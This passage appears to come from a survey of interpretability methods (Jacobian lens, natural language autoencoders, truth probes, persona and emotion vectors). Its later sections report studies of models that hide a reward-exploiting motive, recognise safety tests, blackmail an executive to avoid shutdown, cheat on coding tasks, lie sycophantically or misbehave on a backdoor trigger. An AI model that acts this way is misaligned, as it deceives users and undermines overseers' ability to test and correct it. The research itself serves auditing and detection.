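An experimenter who wants to attribute a concept on the strength of an intervention should therefore report the following, which combines the advice in *Position* with the checks from the other studies:

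- The claim in terms of what the experiment measured. "Patching this direction changed the name in 75% of test sentences" is safer than "the model encodes the order of the names here".
- What the intervention changed, which inputs the new values came from, and what stayed fixed.
- The effect of replacing the whole activation, and of the direction without its disconnected part. If a direction works only with that part, or works when the whole activation does not, it may be waking a dormant pathway.
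- The result of the same search in a network with random weights. If the map is nonlinear, the report should also show how well simpler maps do.
- Predictions for material that played no part in the search, such as new names or a different question.
- The effect of removing the concept as well as inserting it, since inserting it doesn't show that the original answer depended on it.
- Which other circuits, layers or algorithms the experimenter tried, and how many of them passed the same test.

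## Can an activation be translated into words?

A graph of labelled latents leaves out whatever the dictionary missed, and someone still has to work out what the labels mean together. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two methods that turn a whole activation directly into words. The Jacobian lens ranks the words that an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. In a natural language autoencoder, a copy of the model is trained to write a few sentences about the activation.

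### Ranking words by their average effect

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each number in the model's final activation changes when a number in an earlier layer changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated this table for a thousand ordinary prompts, including the effects on later words, and averaged the results for each layer. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens then scores each word in the vocabulary as

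score = *u* · (*Jh*)

Here *h* is the activation, *J* is the average Jacobian for its layer, and *u* holds the weights the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for that word. Combining *J* and *u* gives each word its own direction in the layer.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. In one prompt, a small increase in the first number raises the model's score for "spider" by 1.0 times the increase, and a small increase in the second raises it by 2.0 times the increase. In another prompt, these effects are 0.8 and −2.0. The averages are 0.9 and 0, so the lens's "spider" direction is (0.9, 0), and the activation (3, 1) gets a lens score of 2.7. The second number has the larger effect in both prompts, but it adds nothing to the lens score because its effects cancel in the average.

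This is deliberate, because Gurnee and colleagues wanted concepts that the model could produce text about in many contexts, not effects specific to one prompt. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that averaging favours directions whose effects are consistent across contexts and word positions.

The lens avoids some problems of SAEs. Its labels come from what a direction does to the output, so nobody has to guess them from a latent's strongest activations. It also has no random starting point, so anyone who uses the same model and prompts will get the same directions. Gurnee and colleagues report that their main findings held when they changed the number of prompts and other details of the calculation.

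Typically, about 25 of these directions are active at once in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space component" for the part of an activation that a few of these directions can reconstruct. This component accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the activations.

### From spiders to ants

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, "spider" ranks high in the lens, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's values for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest unchanged, the answer became "6". Similar swaps gave the expected answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

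The Texas swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku left open whether the inserted latents represented California or only made the output "Sacramento" more likely. The same doubt applies here, since the "ant" direction might partly encode "6". But swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers directly, which suggests that the model computed the number from the animal.

Asking different questions about the same concept is a better test. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China, which a direction that only promoted "Beijing" could not do. The method was less reliable in a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words. There, 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, rising to 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that had scored low in the lens before the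 swap.

So the stronger attributions pass the test for use, and the induced mistakes are specific enough to support the labels. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They built a direction for each unspoken concept without using the lens, and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it gave the expected answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space values fixed.

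In other tasks, the remainder can matter more than the J-space part. In an experiment in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), swapping the J-space part left a model's acceptance rate almost unchanged, at 45–47%. Swapping the remainder reduced the rate to zero, as did swapping both parts.

### What the model can do without it

Gurnee and colleagues found tasks that don't depend on the J-space. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model read the question. When asked for the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence had been inserted.

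The lens ranked "Spanish" high in all of these tasks, including the ones where swapping it made no difference. A word's high rank is therefore evidence that the activation carries the information, but not that the model uses it for the task.

The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When the model continued text with a fixed line width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. Replacing the lens values for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. The count that the earlier study found on a six-dimensional curve was presumably present during the first task too, in a form the lens could not detect.

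To find out what depends on the J-space more generally, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. With the strongest version of this ablation:

- The model did about as well as before at multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage.
- It got almost none of the two-step questions right, and did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets.
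- It solved mathematics problems much better when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer immediately.

The lens is therefore better suited to finding concepts that a model is reasoning with than those it uses in routine processing. Gurnee and colleagues concede that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might not pass through the J-space either, so an empty reading cannot show that a model has no representation of deception.

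Individual words also need careful interpretation. After the model had read only "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". Something like "sea animals and the sea" would label that state more selectively than any one of the words. A phrase such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to solve this problem by giving candidate phrases their own directions. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" does not show how the concepts are related, which was Chalmers's objection to reading concepts without propositions.

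### Sentences that lead back to the activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes sentences, so it can in principle express such relations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The activation takes the place of one word in that prompt, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages about it.
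2. The reconstructor reads only those passages and produces an activation.
3. The verbalizer earns a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. The reconstructor learns from the same error.

If *h* is the original activation and *h*′ is the reconstruction, the reward is essentially −‖*h* − *h*′‖². Suppose *h* is (0.6, 0.8). One description leads to the reconstruction (0.8, 0.6), with a squared error of 0.08, and another leads to (0, 1), with a squared error of 0.40. Training makes descriptions like the first more likely.

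The reward does not require the text to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries of the text preceding each activation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries, with instructions to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style of these summaries. The reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations after the first stage and 60–80% by the end.

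### When a false sentence gives the right activation

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. If a verbalizer wrote "cat" for every dog and "dog" for every cat, and the reconstructor had learned the same convention, the reconstructions could be perfect even though every sentence was false.

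The two copies are unlikely to swap the meanings of "cat" and "dog" completely, because training starts from summaries that use words normally. But the reward cannot correct an error that both copies share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French, and found that reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code that depends on the exact wording. These tests would not expose a swap of "cat" and "dog", though, because "chien" would stand for a cat just as "dog" does.

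There is some direct evidence that a text can identify an activation without describing it well. Chalnev independently developed a similar method, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), simple linear probes still classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

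The NLA also invents details. For the line about the carrot and the rabbit, its description of the activation quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check such claims against the text and found false ones at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. They noticed several patterns:

- Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention.
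- Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true.
- Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to check individual claims.

These patterns concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. We don't know whether they also hold for claims about the model's reasoning. For now, a description does better on the selectivity test when it is read as a statement of the theme than as a set of facts.

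### Do the descriptions become more informative?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions revealed information the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores on five such tests rose during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification test rose from 83% to 86%. A language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that the descriptions carry information, but not that an NLA is necessary to get it.

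In a harder test, described in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the open model Qwen3-8B to judge an author's age group, native language or historical period. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the author's text. The activations therefore carried information that was missing from its direct answers.

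Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can make descriptions less useful. Scores for historical period and for describing unspoken mathematical steps rose and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims about the text for a short time at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding them throughout made the descriptions vague. The study is a useful check on a different model, but it isn't independent, because Mossing also worked on the original NLA.

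For the test of use, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description and steered the model with the difference between the activations reconstructed from the original and edited versions. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, changed the rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made Opus 4.6 choose odd numbers more often. This is better evidence than the rhyme result because the edit did not name the answer. Šekrst and Geld point out that it still does not show whether the activation holds a belief about the reward or just a representation of the instructions.

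### Finding a hidden motive

The NLA's most practical test was an audit of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a secret motive. Its developers had trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study, according to which the reward models used in training share certain biases. They then taught it to exploit those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide its reason for doing so. An AI auditor had to discover that the model was aware it was exploiting known biases.

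Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded only 12–15% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

Some of the NLA's descriptions named the Oxford study, but this does not prove that the activation contained it. The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it had learned about the study too. Where a correct clue comes from may not matter for an audit, but it does matter when attributing a concept to an activation. One control would be a verbalizer built from the model before it learned the motive. This looks feasible, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs still reconstruct activations well after light changes to the model's training.

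The Jacobian lens provides a partial check because it doesn't use a second model, which could add its own knowledge. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model with the same kind of hidden motive. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared in a version without the motive.

### Does the model recognise a test?

Both methods have also found signs that a model recognises a safety test without mentioning it. The model might then be behaving well only because it has recognised the test.

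In one such test, an AI assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. While Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments. The model then wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of responses, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

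The fall from 71% to 3% is partly expected, since the lens finds directions that make the model produce those words. The blackmail is better evidence that the model had used the information. But showing that the change came from no longer recognising a test also requires ruling out that removing other active directions would have had the same effect. Words such as "fictional" and "hypoth" fit "this situation is not real" at least as well as "someone is testing me". In the other 93% of runs, the model still refused to blackmail anyone, so recognising the test was not its only reason for behaving well.

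Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied Opus 4.6 with the NLA. In a version of the blackmail test, one description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model had written nothing like it. To measure how often this happened, they took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any of them indicated a test. By this measure, Anthropic reports awareness in 16% of tests for destructive coding and on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

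These percentages are sensitive to false alarms because one description in 50 is enough to count a response as aware. If 0.1% of descriptions wrongly indicated a test, and the errors were independent, about 5% of responses would count as aware. At 0.5%, about 22% would. False alarms are probably rare in real conversations, where the figure is low, but they could be more common on text that looks like an exam.

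Nobody can observe directly whether the model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect such a belief:

- They compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test.
- They steered the model towards or away from a representation of being tested, and the measure rose or fell accordingly.
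- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same each time, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The results show that the descriptions track something that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. One description that counted as aware supports their objection. It described the text only as "consistent with swebench task format", and a model can recognise a benchmark's format without drawing any conclusion about its own situation.

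The measure also misses cases of awareness. On the blackmail test, it found awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, and even descriptions of words right next to such a statement did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

Even a correct description would not show whether recognising the test changed what the model did. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and several other methods were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Finding out whether recognising the test had an effect requires an intervention, such as the ablation in Sonnet 4.5, on the same model and the same test.

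## Can truth, emotion or character be attributed to a direction?

The label "Golden Gate Bridge" on a latent names a topic, so researchers can check it against the text. Labels such as "true", "desperate" or "evil" are often meant to describe the model itself, and researchers can't settle that claim from the text. When Claude 3 Sonnet completed the sentence about how John felt, a latent for sadness helped to produce the word "sad", which described John, not the model. In each case below, we therefore have to ask what else the direction could track.

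### Finding a truth direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction in the LLaMA-2 models that separates true statements from false ones. They used simple statements that people agree are true or agree are false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam".

Marks and Tegmark first used patching to find which activations to study. One prompt ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They copied activations into it, one at a time, from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. Activations in three places affected the answer: at the city's name, at the end of the statement (including its full stop), and at the end of the prompt, just before the model outputs "TRUE" or "FALSE". They chose the second place because by then the model has processed the whole statement but has not yet selected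 an output word.

The direction is the difference between two averages:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones. Suppose these are (3, 1) and (1, 2). Then θ is (2, −1), and the point halfway between the averages is (2, 1.5). A new statement with the activation (2.8, 1) differs from that point by (0.8, −0.5). The dot product of this difference with θ is 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.1, which is positive, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

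In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean, even though the two topics have little in common except that some of the statements are true and others false.

The truth probes must have captured something other than how probable the text was. "The city of Paris is in France" is both true and probable, but after "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on text with probable and improbable endings, and these did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable.

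### Making a false statement count as true

To test whether the models use the direction, Marks and Tegmark added θ to the activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. They measured how far the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE" moved towards its normal preference for the opposite kind of statement. Suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.4 for true ones, a gap of 1.0. If adding θ raises the average for false statements to 0.25, dividing that rise of 0.85 by the gap gives an effect of 0.85.

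The table shows the effects for directions calculated from different training texts. All the test statements were about Spanish words.

| Training text | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
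| Probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The second row is strong evidence that a direction found using statements about cities affects the model's judgements about Spanish. Logistic regression on the same training data classified the Spanish statements about as well, but its direction had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52 in the 13B model. Two probes can therefore be equally accurate when only one of their directions has a large effect on the model's judgements.

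The last row is a problem because adding the direction for probable text made the model call many false statements true, even though that direction is a poor guide to truth in general. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because truth and probability are so strongly correlated for the Spanish statements (0.95). Negated translations would have been a better test. The correlation there is −0.89, so a direction for truth and a direction for probability should push the model's answers in opposite ways.

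### What fails when a sentence contains "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two earlier kinds of truth probe on LLaMA 30B. The first kind, from Azaria and Mitchell, is trained on statements labelled true or false. When trained on other topics, a probe on the model's last layer classified scientific facts with 83% accuracy. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 41%, and to 37% in the two earlier layers they tried. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts to only 53–60%.

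An accuracy of 37% is informative, because a probe that had learned nothing would score about 50%. The probe may have tracked whether the things mentioned belong together, as the earth and orbiting the sun do, regardless of the word "not". *Represented but misread* (2026) found this pattern in two other models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus, before any fine-tuning. A probe trained on simple statements about cities scored false negated statements higher than true ones, by more than one standard deviation on average. After the models were fine-tuned on example answers, the same kind of probe scored the true ones higher. Probes trained on the negated statements had worked even before fine-tuning, so the information was already present, but not along the direction found using the simple statements.

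The second kind of probe needs no labels. Burns and colleagues trained it on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and required only that the two probabilities add up to 1 and that the probe be confident:

loss = (1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

Here *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities that the probe assigns to the plain statement and its negation. A probe that assigns 0.97 to every plain statement and 0.03 to every negation has a loss of only 0.0009, whether or not the statements are true. Levinstein and Herrmann found nearly this solution in the last layer, where the average probabilities were 0.968 and 0.035 and accuracy was 55%.

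They think better data would help but could not remove the underlying problem. To train or test a probe, researchers need statements whose truth nobody disputes. On those statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being commonly believed, easy to verify online or acceptable to say. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would score just as well as one that detected truth, but would fail on the questions where people most want to know what a model thinks. Training without labels doesn't solve this, because the probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and its negation also add up to 1.

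Even a probe that predicts truth perfectly might not show what the model believes, because the model may not use the information the probe detects, as with the randomly assigned word tags that Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict. In Levinstein and Herrmann's analogy, someone can make accurate predictions by reversing the stock tips of an uncle who is always wrong, but the uncle doesn't believe those predictions.

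### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein set out what a representation would need in order to count as belief-like. Each condition is a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy:** the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. True beliefs are supposed to explain why the model succeeds, and representations that are mostly wrong could not do so.
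- **Coherence:** it gives consistent answers when someone rephrases, negates or combines statements. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "The dog is to the left of the cup".
- **Uniformity:** one method reads it in every domain, from cities to the sizes of numbers. A direction that has to be reversed for some topics does not qualify.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

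Uniformity is the most debatable of these conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that a model could track truth piecemeal, and would then in some sense have beliefs but no single representation of them. They include the condition because only a uniform representation lets researchers read a model's beliefs in domains where nobody knows the answer, so a model that fails it may still have beliefs.

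The accuracy condition also needs care with statements that a model may represent as neither true nor false, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way". A two-class probe must classify this as true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes a probe with more than two classes.

Use is the hardest condition to test. Marks and Tegmark changed a model's answer to an explicit question about whether a statement was true. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a more demanding experiment, in which a model advises someone going out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers alter the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it reads as false, the model should recommend the newspaper. But the predicted effect depends on the model's goal, because true beliefs help both an honest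 speaker and a deceiver but lead them to say different things.

### One direction or several?

Recent studies have mostly tested uniformity and coherence. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. From layer 4 onwards in Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect at separating true from false in similar statements. But when the statements were negated, the probes in layers 4–10 nearly always ranked false ones above true ones (area under the curve close to 0). By the middle layers, probes with the same training handled negation well.

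Some earlier disagreements may therefore come from looking at different layers. Layer choice can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, since they used the last few of LLaMA 30B's 60 layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. But it counted any area under the curve above 0.5 as a success, which is a very low bar for a claim about truth.

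Poulis and colleagues also found limits in the later layers. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on a two-city version scored 0.57 on these statements, where guessing would score 0.50. A probe trained on the five-city version scored 0.82, so the layers held some information about whether the statements were true, but the two-city probe's direction missed most of it. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the direction almost perpendicular to the original, but it also helped some probes transfer better between tasks.

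Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specialised truth directions exist side by side. They used five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others. The probes failed in two situations where the model's statements and its knowledge come apart:

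- **Sycophantic lying.** The model first answered a science or mathematics question on its own. Then a user claimed expertise and proposed a different answer, and the model switched to it.
- **Inverted expectations.** The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement went against what the user had asked for.

The five kinds of probe scored about 0.55 in these situations. A probe trained on the inverted statements scored about 0.28 on ordinary ones, so it had probably learned to detect whether a statement fitted the user's request.

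A single probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of a general truth direction. But a joint probe can also succeed by adding up separate directions. Suppose facts are (1, 0) when true and (−1, 0) when false, while answers to a user are (0, 1) when honest and (0, −1) when sycophantic. The direction (1, 1) classifies all four correctly, even though the two distinctions are orthogonal. Transfer to a domain left out of the probe's training is better evidence, and transfer to sycophancy was poor. It was better in the base model (0.74) than after chat training (0.62), so chat training seems to have moved the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other falsehoods.

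Ying and colleagues also steered the model. Steering with specialised directions made it more confident in correct answers, while the general direction made it slightly worse. They concede that the model may encode general truth without using it to answer truthfully.

Researchers can read the truth of simple statements from a direction that works across many topics, and in some models changing that direction changes what the model labels as true. The evidence does not support calling this direction the model's belief. How coherent its readings are depends on the layer and the model, and it does not work uniformly, since it breaks down for counting and for lies told to please a user. So far, the most general direction has also failed the test of whether the model uses it.

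### A villain's voice

Claims about character begin with emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, may also give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such training, and looked for latents that had become more active.

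The most influential was a "toxic persona" latent, whose strongest activations included quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original model give misaligned answers, and decreasing it made the misaligned models behave better, so it passes the test for use in both directions. Its activity also helped predict which models had become misaligned.

The latent's strongest activations fit at least two labels. "Speech of a villain" describes what the latent responds to, while "the model has a bad character" describes what it is supposed to explain. The first label is enough to explain the results of the interventions if narrow training makes the model write its own answers as it would write a villain's lines. This would be a real change in behaviour, but fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse it, whereas "character" in a person suggests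 something more durable.

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors*, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, also from 2025, starts from traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and looks for their directions. The researchers gave two open models contrasting instructions, for example to be evil or to be helpful, and took the difference between the average activations during the two sets of answers, the same calculation as for truth. Adding a trait's vector made the model show the trait more, and subtracting it made the model show it less.

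A vector calculated from instructions to be evil might only represent following those instructions. The best evidence against this comes from models whose behaviour became worse through fine-tuning, without any such prompt. How far training had moved a model along a trait's vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model then showed that trait. But using one trait's vector to predict a different trait still gave correlations of 0.34 to 0.86. The vectors are informative, but part of what they measure is common to several kinds of bad behaviour, so they are less specific than labels like "evil" and "sycophancy" suggest.

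### Three claims about an emotion

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories in which characters felt each of 171 emotions, and calculated a direction for each emotion from the model's activations. Readers could take the results as evidence for three different claims.

The least demanding claim is that the model represents the emotion. The directions also responded to situations that did not name a feeling. For instance, when a user reported taking a painkiller, the "afraid" direction became more active as the dose became more dangerous. This suggests that the direction does not only track words like "scared". But it could represent fear, danger or what a frightened person would say next, and choosing between them would require examples in which one is present without the others.

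A stronger claim is that the representation drives the model's behaviour. In an early version of the model, adding the "desperate" direction made blackmail more frequent in the test with the executive's emails, and adding "calm" made it less frequent. Adding "desperate" also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks it could not solve honestly. The researchers call such states functional emotions because they influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do. But the directions come from stories about characters, so the steering may work by making the model continue the scene as a story about a desperate character. In that case, "desperate" would still be a correct label for the concept that changed the output.

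The third claim is that the model feels the emotion, and neither result is evidence for it. The experiments would come out the same way whether the model had feelings or only used a representation of feelings to predict and write text. Anthropic's researchers likewise say that their findings do not imply any subjective experience. Settling this would take a theory of which physical or computational states involve experience, not more precise steering. Interpretability methods could then check whether a model has those states.

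### Representing deception and deceiving

A model that writes a good story about a swindler has to represent deception, since it must keep track of what the swindler knows and what the victim believes. A "deception" latent that is active while the model writes this story is therefore not evidence that the model is deceiving its reader.

A truth probe that detects when a model says something it represents as false would still not reliably detect deception, because falsehood is neither necessary nor sufficient for deception. An actor's lines may be false without misleading the audience. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, which even a perfect detector of falsehood would miss.

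Asking the model directly is also a hard baseline to beat. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that models scored an average area under the curve of 0.82 when asked to classify their own statements as truthful or untruthful. The best technique, in which a version of the model trained for honesty judged the statements, reached 0.88. These models had learned to lie but not to defend their lies consistently, so a model that did both would probably be harder to catch by asking.

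Suppose that an AI sales assistant tells a buyer that a car's brakes are fine, although the inspection report in its prompt describes them as worn. The assistant may have overlooked the report, it may praise every car out of habit, or it may be deceiving the buyer to make the sale. Several experiments would help to tell these apart:

1. Check whether the activations carry the information that the brakes are worn while the model writes the sentence. If they don't, the likeliest explanation is a mistake.
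2. Replace "worn" with "sound" inside the model. The sentence about the brakes should stay the same, since it is now what an honest assistant would say, but any attempt to draw attention away from the report should stop.
3. Tell the model that the buyer has read the report, or change its internal representation of what the buyer knows. Lying would now be pointless, so a deceiver should change its answer, while a habit should persist.
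4. Remove the reason for lying, for example by making the sale worth nothing to the assistant. If the false statement disappears, it depended on that goal.

The third and fourth experiments matter most, because deceiving someone means trying to give them a false belief. Researchers have trained models to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. A latent might predict that behaviour perfectly, even though the model may only have learned to respond to the phrase, regardless of what anyone believes.

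All four results would also fit a model that is playing a dishonest salesman, since it would have to track the buyer's beliefs and the salesman's goals to play the part. Researchers could check whether the same goal guides the model when nothing in the prompt suggests that role. Williams and colleagues ask whether current models have the mental states that lying requires, and for some models there may be no definite answer. The buyer would be just as misled by a model playing a dishonest salesman.
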